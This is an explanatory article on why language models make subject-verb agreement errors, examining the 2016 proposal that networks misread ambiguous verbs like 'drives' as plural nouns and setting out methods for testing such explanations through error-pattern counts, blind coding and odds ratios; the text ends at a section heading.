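# Explaining language model errors by misread words: noun-verb ambiguity and the inference from error patterns to features

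## Subject-verb agreement, ambiguous words and what an error can show

In English, a present-tense verb has to match its subject in number, as in "the key is rusty" and "the keys are rusty". Language models, which generate text by predicting it word by word, get this match right most of the time. Researchers study the sentences they get wrong because the errors may show how the models process grammar. One such sentence is "The ship that the player drives has a very high speed". Suppose a model reads as far as "drives" and prefers "have" to "has" as the next word. The subject, "ship", is singular, and so is "player", the only other noun before the verb, so the plural must have come from somewhere else. The obvious candidate is "drives", which is a verb here but a plural noun in "the hard drives".

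The example comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), by Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg. Their networks only had to choose whether the coming verb should be singular or plural, and they chose plural. Explaining this choice by the word "drives" means claiming that the network treated the verb as a plural noun. This explanation is easy to think of but much harder to establish, because several different processes inside a model could produce the same error.

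### How to test agreement in a language model

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word. After "The key to the cabinets", it might give 2% to "is", 1% to "are" and the rest to thousands of other words. To test agreement, a researcher compares the probabilities of two forms of one verb at the same place, and counts the model as correct if the right form is more probable. Saying that a model "prefers" a form means only that it gives that form the higher probability. Linzen and colleagues scored their own language model this way, on pairs such as "write" and "writes", and later work has largely kept the method. More precisely, models assign probabilities to tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, used models for which "admire" is one token and "admires"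 is two, so they added the log-probabilities of the pieces, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

The score only compares the probabilities of the two verb forms. A model can fail an item even if it would hardly ever write either form at that point, and it can pass by a tiny margin. On average, though, the gap between right and wrong forms is wide. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested eleven transformers, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, on sentences such as "The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly was designed". They measured surprisal, the negative log probability of a word in its context. It averaged 5.5 bits for grammatical verbs and 11.3 bits for ungrammatical ones, or typical probabilities of roughly 1 in 45 and 1 in 2,500.

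Agreement is the match in number between an English present-tense verb and the head of its subject. The head is the noun that the rest of the subject phrase modifies. In "the keys to the cabinet", the head is "keys", so the verb has to be "are". An attractor is a noun that stands between the head and the verb and has the opposite number from the head, like "cabinet" in that phrase. It is called an attractor because verbs tend to agree with it instead of the head. People often make this mistake. *Broken Agreement* (Bock and Miller, 1991) collects examples from spoken English such as "The time for fun and games are over", where the verb agrees with "games" instead of the head, "time".

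Transformers show the same tendency. In the test by von der Malsburg and Padó, changing "poster" to "posters" after a singular "slogan" lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb, "were", by 2.4 bits, which makes it about five times as probable. The eleven models had at most 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) also tested small models, two versions of Qwen3-VL, which takes both images and text. These models became less accurate as attractors increased from none to three, but they stayed above chance even for invented nouns whose grammatical number they could have learned only from pictures.

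The ship sentence has no attractor in this sense. "Player" is singular, like "ship", and ought to do no harm.

### Why English invites the confusion

In English, the ending -s marks a noun as plural but a present-tense verb as singular.

| | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | the drive | the drives |
| Verb | the player drives | the players drive |

Bock and Miller point out that every English verb except "be" distinguishes singular from plural only in the third person of the present tense, while nearly all countable nouns mark the difference.

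Noun-verb ambiguity occurs when one written form can be either a noun or a verb, as with "drives", "lands", "visits", "paints" and "heads". "Chooses" can only be a verb, and "trays" only a noun. The ambiguous class is large because English freely turns nouns into verbs. In *Throwing fuel on the embers* (2016), for example, a footballer "shoulders" an opponent aside, "heads" the ball and "legs it back" to the goal. Some ambiguous words lean towards the noun and others towards the verb. In *The role of category ambiguity in normal and impaired lexical processing*, Lukic, Krauska and colleagues (2023) asked people to put either "the" or "to" before single words. Healthy participants chose "the" more often for "paint", whose verb use derives from the noun, and "to" more often for "visit", whose noun use derives from the verb. A language model may not lean as people do, but it would be rash to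 assume that every ambiguous form is equally likely to mislead it.

Because -s marks plural nouns but singular verbs, misreading one of these verbs as a noun always reverses its number. The singular verb "drives" becomes a plural noun, and the plural verb "drive" becomes a singular noun. If misreading causes the error in the ship sentence, then "The ships that the players drive have a very high speed" should pull a model towards "has". The explanation therefore predicts errors in both directions, while the original example could show only one.

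In a noun-noun compound, one noun modifies another. The last noun is the head, and the verb agrees with it, so the correct form is "conservation refugees live", not "lives". English forms these compounds so freely that "the player drives" can be one, with "player" modifying the plural noun "drives".

On that reading, "have" would be grammatical. "The ship that the player drives have damaged" is an odd way to begin a sentence, but it is well formed and means that the drives did the damage. A misread "drives" could therefore produce the same wrong verb in two ways. It could be an attractor, a plural near the verb that affects its form while "ship" remains the subject, or it could itself become the subject of the next verb.

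### Where a heuristic and the correct rule differ

In this field, a heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer on most inputs by using a feature that only correlates with that answer. The standard example for agreement is "agree with the most recent noun", which doesn't mention subjects but is very accurate.

| Sentence | Head of the subject | Most recent noun | Verb by the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
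| The key is rusty. | key | key | is (correct) |
| The keys to the cabinets are rusty. | keys | cabinets | are (correct) |
| The key to the cabinets is rusty. | key | cabinets | are (wrong) |

A model that answers the first two correctly might be following either rule. In the second, the heuristic uses the wrong noun but still produces the right verb. Only "The key to the cabinets" distinguishes a model that finds the subject from one that uses the nearest noun, and such sentences are scarce. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) reports that 95% of subject-verb pairs in Wikipedia have no attractor between them, and only 0.25% have three or more. The heuristic is therefore right at least 95% of the time on ordinary text. Linzen and colleagues note that it is always wrong when the last noun before the verb is an attractor. An overall accuracy of 95% is poor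 evidence that a model has learned anything about subjects.

Explanations from errors depend on inputs where a heuristic and the correct rule give different answers. The two agree on most inputs, so only those where they differ can reveal which one a model uses. These inputs vary with the heuristic, so no single sentence rules out every shortcut. "The key to the cabinets is rusty" tests whether a model makes the verb agree with the most recent noun, but a model that always used the first noun would still get it right. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) includes sentences meant to catch that second shortcut, such as one in which bankers know that an officer smiles. The first noun is plural, but "smiles" has to be singular.

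For this reason the useful evidence is usually an error pattern, the distribution of a model's errors and successes over kinds of input, rather than a single error. Bock and Miller used such patterns to study people long before anyone used them to study transformers. They reasoned that if speakers choose a verb partly by meaning, a noun next to the verb should attract it more strongly when it names a living thing than when it names an object, since living things are more typical subjects. "The blanket on the babies were small" would then be a more common slip than "The baby on the blankets were small". In their experiments, speakers completed the beginnings of sentences. Whether the nearby noun was plural had a large effect on the errors, but whether it was animate had none. Either slip alone would have shown only an agreement error, but comparing the two separated two features that might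 have influenced the verb.

The same method can reveal heuristics in language models that an average score hides. Michaelov and Arnett followed models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training and scored each type of sentence separately. At first the models gave "is" a higher probability than "are" almost regardless of the subject, as word frequency alone would produce, so they scored high on singular subjects and low on plural ones. Then accuracy rose on plural subjects, except where a singular attractor followed them, and dropped sharply on singular subjects with a plural attractor, as one would expect if the models had begun to choose the verb based on the word just before it. Only later did accuracy improve on all types together. The averaged score showed little of this. Michaelov and Arnett call their study exploratory and leave open whether the models were tracking pairs of adjacent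 words or something more general. Their caution is warranted because the word before the verb in their sentences was also the most recent noun.

In the ship sentence, the correct rule gives "has" because the subject is "ship", and the most-recent-noun heuristic also gives "has" because it uses "player", so neither predicts the error. The heuristic gives "have" only if "drives" counts as a noun. The example therefore supports, if anything, a combination of a rule about nearby nouns and a mistake about which words are nouns. A test that finds no effect of "drives" could be evidence against either part.

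### Three claims about one error

Someone who says that a model "took the verb for a noun" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that sentences with ambiguous verbs appear among the failures. A stronger claim is that these verbs cause the errors. The strongest is that the model internally represents the verb as a noun. Evidence for the weakest claim is often wrongly treated as evidence for the strongest.

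To link a model's errors to a type of word, one has to count how often that type appears in its successes as well as its errors. If ambiguous verbs are just as common in the sentences the model gets right, their presence in the failures is not evidence that ambiguity caused them. There is some reason to expect models to get many sentences with ambiguous words right. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) reports experiments in which introducing additional ambiguous words generally did not harm the performance of transformer models, although the models became worse at generating the ambiguous words themselves. The experiments concerned ambiguity in general and did not single out nouns and verbs before an agreeing verb, but they do show that the presence of an ambiguous word in a failed sentence is not enough to explain the failure.

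If the word type causes the errors, they should disappear when the verb is unambiguous and everything else stays the same, as in "The ship that the player chooses has a very high speed". But the errors could have other causes. The relative clause "that the player drives" might be hard for the model whatever verb it contains. The model might also prefer "have" to "has". *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes a bias in some models towards whichever form of an infrequent verb was more common in training. "Have" is a frequent verb, but it is also the infinitive, and a model may favour it for that reason alone.

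The closest thing to causal evidence in recent work comes from research on syncretism, in which one form serves several grammatical functions. Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, compared phrases such as "the statue in the elves' garden" and "the statue in the elf's gardens". A subject could have the form "gardens", but not the possessive form "elves'". In GPT-2, an early transformer, making "garden" plural lowered the surprisal of a wrong plural verb nearly four times as much as making "elf's" plural. This fits the idea that a word interferes more with agreement when its form would allow it to be the subject. But "gardens" is also right next to the verb, unlike "elves'", so position may account for part of the difference. In German, where the two forms occupy the same position, Turk and Neu found almost no difference in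 their model. The English result makes a causal role for ambiguous forms plausible but does not settle the case of "drives".

Even a demonstrated causal effect would not show that the model represents "drives" as a noun. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word with its category, so this kind of mistake is visible in its output. *Cross-Domain Evaluation of POS Taggers* (2023), for example, found a tagger that labelled the verbs "details" and "tasks" as plural nouns. A language model outputs probabilities for the next word, and researchers have to infer a category from them. They also have to exclude a simpler explanation. "Drives" occurs in training text as a plural noun, in phrases like "the drives have failed", so a model could learn that "have" often follows "drives" without learning any category. This explanation is plausible. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and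 Tabor (2026) trained a small model on 100 million words and found that it went wrong on agreement across a relative clause early in training and never recovered. They attribute the failure to the pull of adjacent words that go well together. If a model made the error for this reason, replacing "drives" with "chooses" would remove it, but the claim that the model had mistaken a verb for a noun would still be false.

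Looking inside the model does not settle the matter at once either. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tracked words with several meanings through the layers of three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The internal states for the different meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and then partly converged, while the difference between the next-word predictions was greatest at the very end. An intervention on the late states showed that the distinction between meanings still determined the output, even though similarity alone suggested it was fading. If the state for "drives" resembled the states of nouns, that would therefore be a reason to look further, but finding out whether the resemblance has anything to do with "have" would need a separate experiment.

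## The 2016 error analysis that proposed the noun-verb explanation

Linzen and colleagues used subject-verb agreement to test whether a network with no built-in grammar could learn a rule that depends on sentence structure. The noun-verb explanation takes up only a few lines near the end of their paper, where they describe some of the sentences their networks got wrong. How far the explanation can be trusted depends on what those networks learned to do and how the researchers picked the sentences.

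### The task and the network

The researchers took English Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb and cut each one off just before the verb. The network had to predict whether the missing verb was singular or plural, such as "plural" for "The keys to the cabinet". The original verb gave the correct answer, so nobody had to mark subjects by hand. This produced about 1.35 million problems, one per sentence. The researchers used about 121,500 for training, another 13,500 to decide when to stop training, and the remaining 1.21 million for testing. They made the test set this large to get enough examples of rare constructions.

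They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sentence one word at a time and updates its memory, a fixed number of values, after each word. The memory held 50 values, and a simple classifier turned them into an answer after the last word. They trained the network 20 times from different random starting points and averaged the error rates.

The network received each word as a single unit, without its letters, so at the start of training "drive" and "drives" were as unrelated as "drive" and "cabinet". The network could learn a noun's number only from the verbs that went with it. It learned this well. When Linzen and colleagues plotted the network's internal vectors for nouns, the direction of greatest variation separated singular from plural almost perfectly. But they plotted only words used as one part of speech more than 90% of the time. This excluded the strongly ambiguous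 words, which matter most to the noun-verb explanation.

The network's vocabulary contained the 10,000 most common words. The researchers replaced every rarer word, 9.6% of the running text, with a label for its part of speech. Since the labels distinguish plural nouns from singular verbs, a rare verb reached the network already marked as a verb. Unless the labelling software had made a mistake, the network could misread a verb only if it was in the vocabulary.

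### What the network got right and wrong

| Test sentences | Errors |
|---|---|
| All | 0.83% |
| Singular subject, last noun before the verb is a plural attractor | 6.5% |
| Plural subject, last noun before the verb is a singular attractor | 5.4% |
| Four attractors | 17.6% |
| One attractor, no relative clause | 3.2% |
| One attractor, relative clause introduced by "that" or a similar word | 9.9% |
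| One attractor, relative clause without such a word | 25% |

For comparison, always answering "singular" would be wrong 32% of the time, because 32% of the subjects are plural.

The paper's example of the hardest kind of sentence is "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill". Misreading the verb "lists" as a plural noun would favour "are", which is correct. The same is true whenever the attractor is the subject of the relative clause. The clause's verb then agrees with the attractor, so misreading it as a noun reverses its number to match the head. Misreading a verb can cause an error only if the verb has the same number as the head, as "drives" does with "ship". The 25% error rate is therefore no evidence that the network misread verbs.

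The 2016 paper also tested two networks trained only on the nouns before the verb, in their original order. One received only common nouns and had an error rate of 4.2%, while the other also received pronouns and names and had an error rate of 4.5%. About 95% of agreement in Wikipedia can therefore be predicted without verbs, prepositions or "that". When the last noun was an attractor, however, the error rates rose to 46.4% and 40%, compared with about 6% for the full network. The full network must therefore get a good deal of information from the other words, including verbs. This makes the noun-verb explanation more plausible, because an ambiguous verb could not cause errors in a network that ignored verbs.

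The baselines also allow a comparison that Linzen and colleagues do not report. From the ship sentence, a noun-only network receives only "ship" and "player", both singular. If it predicts "singular" where the full network predicts "plural", the error must come from the words that only the full network received, though the comparison would not show whether "drives" was responsible.

Neither the full network nor the baselines were language models. The authors also trained a language model of the same size, which had an error rate of 6.78%, eight times that of the full network and higher than that of either noun-only baseline. A much larger language model from Google, with about a billion parameters, failed on 28.5% of a sample of sentences with one attractor. However, the error analysis covers just the full network, which was trained only to predict number. That network made the error on the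 ship sentence, and the paper does not establish that either language model made the same error.

This narrowness rules out one rival explanation, a general preference for the word "have", because this network never chose between words. In its data, 68% of the subjects were singular, so any general bias it had was probably towards the singular, and something in the ship sentence pushed it towards the plural.

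### The three classes of error

For the error analysis, the authors collected the 8,890 sentences that most of the 20 runs got wrong and read a sample of 200. They put the 8,890 at "about 0.6%" of the cases, which is slightly too low. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) reused the data and lists 1,211,080 sentences in the test set, so the correct figure is 0.73%.

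Keeping only sentences that most runs got wrong removes many errors caused by chance in training. An average run made about 10,000 errors. Even if only 11 of the 20 runs got each of the 8,890 sentences wrong, these sentences would still account for nearly half of all errors. Many of the errors therefore recurred across runs, and their cause must lie in the sentences or in the training data that all the runs shared.

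Many of the errors were ordinary attraction errors, and others were hard to interpret. The authors then describe three classes they found more interesting.

The first class consists of noun-noun compounds. The networks predicted a singular verb after "Conservation refugees", where the original continues "live in a world colored in shades of gray", and after "Information technology (IT) assets commonly", where the original has "hold". The 2016 paper concludes that the networks had not mastered the structure of compounds. Agreement with the nearest noun cannot explain these errors, because in both sentences that noun is also the head and would have given the right verb. Agreement with the first noun would explain both errors, and so would a general bias towards the singular. Kuncoro and colleagues found that the verb agrees with the first noun in around 80% of the test sentences with several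 attractors, so favouring that noun would often give a network the right answer there. The 2016 paper's introduction goes further and describes mistakes as much more common in compounds and in relative clauses without "that", but the paper gives error rates for the relative clauses and none for compounds.

The noun-verb explanation belongs to the second class. Besides the ship sentence, the paper gives one other example, which ends "if the area where the lander lands is typical of the surrounding terrain". The networks predicted a plural verb in both sentences, although neither contains a plural noun. In each, a singular head noun is followed by a clause with a singular subject, and that clause ends with the ambiguous verb, right before the verb to be predicted. The ambiguous word, the embedded clause or the unusual sequence of two verbs might have caused the errors, and these two examples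 alone can't show which.

In the third class of errors, the subject's number is hard to determine. "Aircraft" has the same form in the singular and the plural, and nothing before the verb in "Rabaul-based Japanese aircraft make three dive-bombing attacks" shows which is meant. In the other example, "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy for a 62 kilobyte article", the writer treats five paragraphs as a single length. The networks predicted a plural verb, which the ordinary rule requires after "paragraphs", and this counts as an error only because the writer chose "is". Linzen and colleagues saw these cases as a limitation of their task, which tests both whether a network can find the subject and whether it knows the subject's number.

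A later study, *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018), used much the same procedure but excluded sentences whose subject and verb differ in number, on the grounds that they reflect mistakes by the parsing software or Wikipedia editors. That rule would have removed "5 paragraphs is". When a network fails on fewer than 1% of sentences, a small number of such cases can make up a noticeable share of its failures.

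### What the authors claimed and what they left untested

Linzen and colleagues proposed the noun-verb explanation tentatively. They wrote that some ambiguous verbs "seem to have been misanalyzed as plural nouns" and that the networks predicted a plural verb "possibly because of" the words "drives" and "lands". They offered all three classes to "motivate future experiments".

The explanation is hedged but quite specific. The paper proposes that the network misread verbs as nouns and that these verbs then "act as attractors". On this account, "ship" remains the subject and "drives" interferes. The network might instead have read "the player drives" as a compound noun and made it the subject of the next verb. The paper's first class of errors counts somewhat against this alternative. After "conservation refugees", the networks predicted a singular verb even though the plural noun came last,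 so if they had read "player drives" as a compound, they should often have predicted a singular verb there too.

The same comparison raises a problem for the attractor account. In one case, a real plural noun right before the verb did not make the prediction plural, while in the other, a supposed plural noun in the same position did. These results don't contradict each other, because the words differ and the networks handled most sentences correctly. But the two explanations need to be reconciled, and the paper does not try to do this.

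The paper gives no count for any of the classes, so "drives" and "lands" may be the only two cases of their kind among the 200 sentences, or two of thirty. The authors also did not check how often ambiguous verbs appear in the sentences the networks got right.

They also did not change the sentences to see whether the error would go away, for example by replacing "drives" with a verb that cannot be a noun. The subject noun, "ship", could also have contributed to the error. *Language Model Behavior* reports that agreement accuracy in later models depends on the particular subject noun, apparently for reasons other than its frequency.

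Finally, nobody examined the network's state after "drives", although the paper's own method would have allowed it. Elsewhere, the paper plots the activity of the network's 50 units word by word for 80 constructed sentence beginnings, such as "The toys that the boy". One unit followed the number of the most recent noun. A switch in that unit from singular to plural at "drives" would have been fairly direct evidence of a misreading. But all the constructed beginnings stop before the verb of the relative clause, and the paper does not plot the ship sentence.

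### Whole words and word endings

The network had no access to letters, so it could not have inferred from the ending -s that "drives" was plural. It could only have learned this from training sentences in which "drives" was a noun with a plural verb. Replacing "drives" with "chooses" would therefore remove the noun-verb ambiguity for this network, even though "chooses" shares its ending with plural nouns.

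When a current language model splits a word into several tokens, the ending can be one of them. The model might associate that ending with plural nouns, so "chooses" could mislead it too. Comparing "drives" with "chooses" would then show the effect of the whole word but could miss the effect of the ending.

Word endings can matter a good deal when a network has access to them. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, trained an LSTM on Basque, where the verb agrees with its object as well as its subject. The network received each word along with sequences of one to five letters from it. In Basque, the ending -ak can mark either the singular subject of a transitive verb or a plural noun in the absolutive, the case of objects and of intransitive subjects. When they left out sentences with -ak, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 90.9% for the number of transitive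 subjects, which cut errors by nearly a third, and from 93.8% to 96.6% for absolutives, which cut them by almost half.

Of the early follow-up studies, this one comes closest to a controlled test of whether ambiguous forms cause agreement errors. But -ak is ambiguous between two roles of a noun, not between a noun and a verb as in the ship sentence, and sentences without -ak may be easier for other reasons.

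Reading individual letters does not by itself make agreement easier for a language model. Kuncoro and colleagues compared models that read whole words with one that read single characters. According to Jia (2019), in a reading-group post with the same title as their paper, the character model's error rate was 6% with one attractor and 27.8% with four, roughly twice that of the best word model. Kuncoro and colleagues point out that the distance between subject and verb is much longer when counted in characters. They did not report results for ambiguous verbs separately.

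### What later studies found

The 2016 networks were tiny, and their errors might reflect their size. Size does matter for language models. According to Jia, the word model of Kuncoro and colleagues, which had 350 units instead of 50 and was tuned more carefully, made 1.3% errors without attractors and 3.0% with one. The 2016 language model made about 7% and 33%. For networks trained directly on number, *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* compared 50 units with 1,000 and found the same qualitative pattern of errors, at a slightly lower rate with 1,000. But that pattern concerned attraction by real nouns, so misreading verbs could still be a weakness of small networks.

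Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, repeated the number task with about 24 million examples. In one experiment they kept only the 100 most common words and replaced all others with part-of-speech labels. Accuracy fell, both for LSTMs and for a network of a different design, although they had expected the labels to help by exposing the structure of the sentence. The labels also remove nearly all noun-verb ambiguity, because a word like "drives" is replaced by a label that marks it as a noun or a verb. If misread verbs had been a major source of errors, one would have expected some improvement. However, the labels also remove the meanings of words, which help a network work out which words go together, and this loss may have outweighed any gain. The result makes it unlikely that ambiguity was the main obstacle, but ambiguity could still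 explain a small class of errors like the one in the ship sentence.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, controlled for the ambiguity. They tested LSTM language models on real sentences and on nonsense versions, made by replacing the content words with random words that had the same grammatical features. They excluded replacement forms that appeared as another part of speech more than 10% of the time, and noted that English forms that are both plural nouns and singular verbs are especially frequent. On the real sentences, their models reached 81.0% accuracy in English, compared with 92.1% to 96.1% in Italian, Hebrew and Russian. They conjectured that English was harder partly because so many of its words are ambiguous.

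Gulordava and colleagues found opposite results for their two English constructions. When the model had to match a second verb to an earlier one, accuracy was 67.5% on real sentences and 82.5% on nonsense, and they attribute the higher score on nonsense to reduced ambiguity. Their example is "if you have any questions or need". A model that gives "needs" a higher probability there may be continuing with a noun, as in "any questions or needs", which is grammatical. The ambiguous word is the one the model has to predict, so the test can count a valid prediction as an error.

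The ship sentence uses the other construction, agreement across an embedded clause. Accuracy on this construction fell from 89.6% on real sentences to 68.7% on nonsense sentences, even though the nonsense sentences contained fewer ambiguous words. As in Bernardy and Lappin's experiment, removing ambiguity together with meaning made the task harder. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the two constructions together had only 41 real English sentences.

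None of these follow-ups compared an ambiguous verb with an unambiguous one in the same sentence. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) studied more directly how models interpret ambiguous words. It found that GPT-2 slightly favored the noun on average, but that its preference varied widely between sentences. If the 2016 networks varied as much, "drives" and "lands" may be poor evidence of how they handled other ambiguous verbs.

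## Collecting errors and counting what they have in common

"Drives" and "lands" suggest an explanation, but two examples cannot show that ambiguous verbs are more common in the sentences a model gets wrong than in the ones it gets right. To find out, a researcher has to collect both errors and correct answers, and count the ambiguous verbs in each. The counting is simple, and researchers' mistakes mostly come from choices they make before reading any sentences.

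### Choosing which sentences to read

The task and the scoring method determine what counts as an error. A researcher could compare the probabilities that a language model gives to two forms of one verb, or compare its total probability for all singular verbs with its total for all plural verbs. Linzen and colleagues noted that ambiguous words might distort the second comparison more. For example, "drives" would add to the singular verb total even where the model was expecting a plural noun, so the scoring itself could produce noun-verb errors.

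The next step is to run several separately trained copies of the network and keep the sentences that most of them get wrong. The 2016 study used this method to select the 200 cases that its authors read by hand. Few researchers can afford to train a large language model 20 times, so the closest substitute is to test several different models and keep the errors they share. Any conclusion then applies only to what those models have in common.

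The same rule has to define the correct cases. If an error is a sentence that at least 11 of 20 copies get wrong, then every other sentence is a correct case, including those that nine copies get wrong. A researcher who counts a sentence as correct only when all 20 copies get it right will compare the hardest sentences with the easiest, and almost anything that makes a sentence harder will appear to cause the errors.

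The researcher then draws a random sample from each group. Two hundred errors are enough to estimate the size of a common class but not a rare one. A class that makes up 12% of such a sample probably makes up between 8% and 17% of all the errors. A class that makes up 1% of all the errors has a 13% chance of not appearing in the sample. The sample should also be new. The idea about "drives" came from reading 200 sentences, so a count of ambiguous verbs in those sentences would include the examples that prompted it. The researcher could draw the new sample from the other 8,690 errors in the 2016 data.

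### Coding the sentences

Coding a sentence means recording which properties from a fixed list it has. The researcher should define these properties before anyone starts coding, because people who write definitions while looking at the errors tend to write them so that the striking examples count. "Contains an ambiguous verb", for example, is too loose, since it would include every sentence with "does", which is also the plural of "doe". The definition could require that the form be a noun in at least 10% of its uses, which is close to the limit Gulordava and colleagues set for their replacement words. It could also require that the ambiguous verb stand between the subject and the verb to be predicted, and that it have the same number as the subject, because otherwise misreading it as a noun would favour the right answer.

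Two people should then code the sentences independently, with errors and correct cases shuffled together and the model's answers hidden. A coder who knows the model failed on a sentence will look harder for a cause. Comparing the two coders' results shows whether the definitions are clear enough for different people to apply them the same way.

The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as

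κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels independently, at the same rates as before. The correction matters most for rare properties. Suppose each coder finds an ambiguous verb in 32 of 400 sentences, and they agree on 380 of the 400. That is 95% agreement, but two people marking 8% of the sentences at random would already agree on 85%, so kappa is only 0.66. On a widely used scale this still counts as "substantial".

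The definitions should describe only the sentence, since two readers can check whether it contains an ambiguous verb. They have no way to check whether the model misread that verb, so a coder who records a misreading has assumed what the study is meant to find out.

Categories that refer to causes are also hard to apply consistently. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had a language model grade answers to maths problems in eleven languages. The grader judged whether each answer was correct, and whether the solver had noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers judged 179 of the same answers. They agreed with the grader almost perfectly on correctness (kappa 0.93), but barely better than chance on the reason for the failure (kappa 0.09).

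Half of the failures in Beesetty's data also showed evidence for more than one category, but the procedure tested the categories in a fixed order and kept only the first that applied. Depending on the order, the main category accounted for between 26% and 76% of the failures. Agreement errors can pose the same problem, because a present-tense verb between a subject and its own verb always belongs to an embedded clause, and that clause often contains an attractor too. Each sentence should therefore receive every label that fits it.

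### Why the correct cases are indispensable

The numbers in this example are invented. Two coders read 200 errors and 200 correct cases and counted the sentences with an ambiguous verb. They used the definition above, including the condition that the verb has the same number as the subject.

| | Errors | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| With an ambiguous verb | 24 | 8 |
| Without one | 176 | 192 |

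The errors alone show only that 12% of them contain such a verb. Among the correct cases, the share is 4%. The odds ratio compares the two groups:

(24 / 176) / (8 / 192) ≈ 3.3

The odds of finding an ambiguous verb are thus about three times as high among the errors. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 7.5, so the association is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but its size is uncertain, mainly because the estimate depends on just eight correct cases.

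In the sample, 24 of the 32 sentences with an ambiguous verb are errors. This 75% does not estimate how often the model fails on such sentences, because the researcher chose to make errors half of the sample. Calculating the real failure rate requires the overall error rate. Suppose it is 0.7%, about the rate of majority errors in the 2016 study. Then 100,000 sentences contain 700 errors and 99,300 correct cases, which divide as follows.

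| | Errors | Correct cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an ambiguous verb | 84 | 3,972 | 2.1% |
| Without one | 616 | 95,328 | 0.64% |

The same result follows directly from Bayes' rule:

P(error | ambiguous verb) = (0.12 × 0.007) / (0.12 × 0.007 + 0.04 × 0.993) ≈ 0.021

Errors are three times as common when the verb is ambiguous, but the model still gets 98% of these sentences right. Reading the verb as a noun would have favoured the wrong answer in all of them. So the model can't generally be reading such verbs as nouns, at least not in a way that decides the number of the next verb. Either it misreads them only under some further condition, or the misreading is usually too weak to change the answer.

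The table also shows that ambiguity could explain only about 8% of the 700 errors. At the 0.64% rate, the 4,056 sentences with an ambiguous verb would have produced 26 errors anyway, which leaves 58 that ambiguity might account for.

Even those 58 may have another cause. Suppose that 40 of the 200 errors and 13 of the 200 correct cases have an embedded clause between the subject and the verb, and that these include every sentence with an ambiguous verb. Ambiguous verbs then appear in 24 of the 40 errors (60%) and 8 of the 13 correct cases (62%). Among sentences with such a clause, they are no more common in the errors than in the correct cases, so the clause would explain the whole association. A researcher can guard against this by choosing correct cases that also have an embedded clause, but this only works for causes that someone has thought of.

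Correct answers can also reveal a bias in the method of analysis. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model edited a program for the correct rule, looking for a version that would produce that answer. The editing procedure could never make a program longer. On the puzzles with human-written programs, the programs for people's wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the originals, but when the researchers ran correct answers through the same procedure, those programs were also 5.2% shorter. Only the remaining 13.9 percentage points could be evidence that people had used simpler rules when they made errors.

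### Errors that are not the model's

Some sentences count as errors even though the model chose the correct verb form. This happens when the answer is taken from the original text and the writer made a mistake. If someone wrote "The time for fun and games are over", a network that answers "singular" is marked wrong. If 0.2% of the verbs in a corpus had the wrong number and the model gave the proper form for all of them, these mistakes would account for more than a quarter of its errors at an overall error rate of 0.7%.

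Sometimes the writer and the model are both right. Two examples from Linzen and colleagues are "group", which some dialects allow with either a singular or a plural verb, and "5 paragraphs is". Annotation conventions can have a similar effect. In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), the language model GPT-4o-mini labelled the parts of speech in 25 sentences with about 90% accuracy, and many of its "errors" were defensible labels that departed from the corpus's conventions. The paper calls language models "effectively flawless" at the task when they have good instructions, but 25 sentences are far too few to support that claim.

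In the 2016 study, a parser identified the attractors and relative clauses in the test sentences, so a wrong parse could put a sentence in the wrong class. Software may also choose which verbs a model has to predict. If it mistakes the plural noun "heads" for a verb, the test will include an item with no right answer.

A small number of bad items can look like a type of model failure. Beesetty's grader reported the dropped-detail failure 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did. Most of this excess came from one round of two problems, in which the Bengali and Chinese translations lacked a clause that the official answer depended on. The models had solved the problems as printed, and the grader misclassified the mismatch as bad reasoning. Outside that round, the ratio was 1.17.

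Both the errors and the correct cases contain wrong labels, so deleting doubtful cases only from the errors would make the two groups differ in a way that has nothing to do with the model. For example, if the writer mistakenly put "are" after "the time for fun and games", a model that predicts "are" because of attraction is counted as correct. The coders should mark doubtful labels in the shuffled sample, before they know which sentences are errors, and the researcher can then report the counts with and without them. LeGris and colleagues wrote general rules for discarding answers that were blank, copied from another grid, or within a cell or two of the correct one. These rules removed 15.6% of the distinct wrong answers people had given.

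### When the tagger has the same weakness

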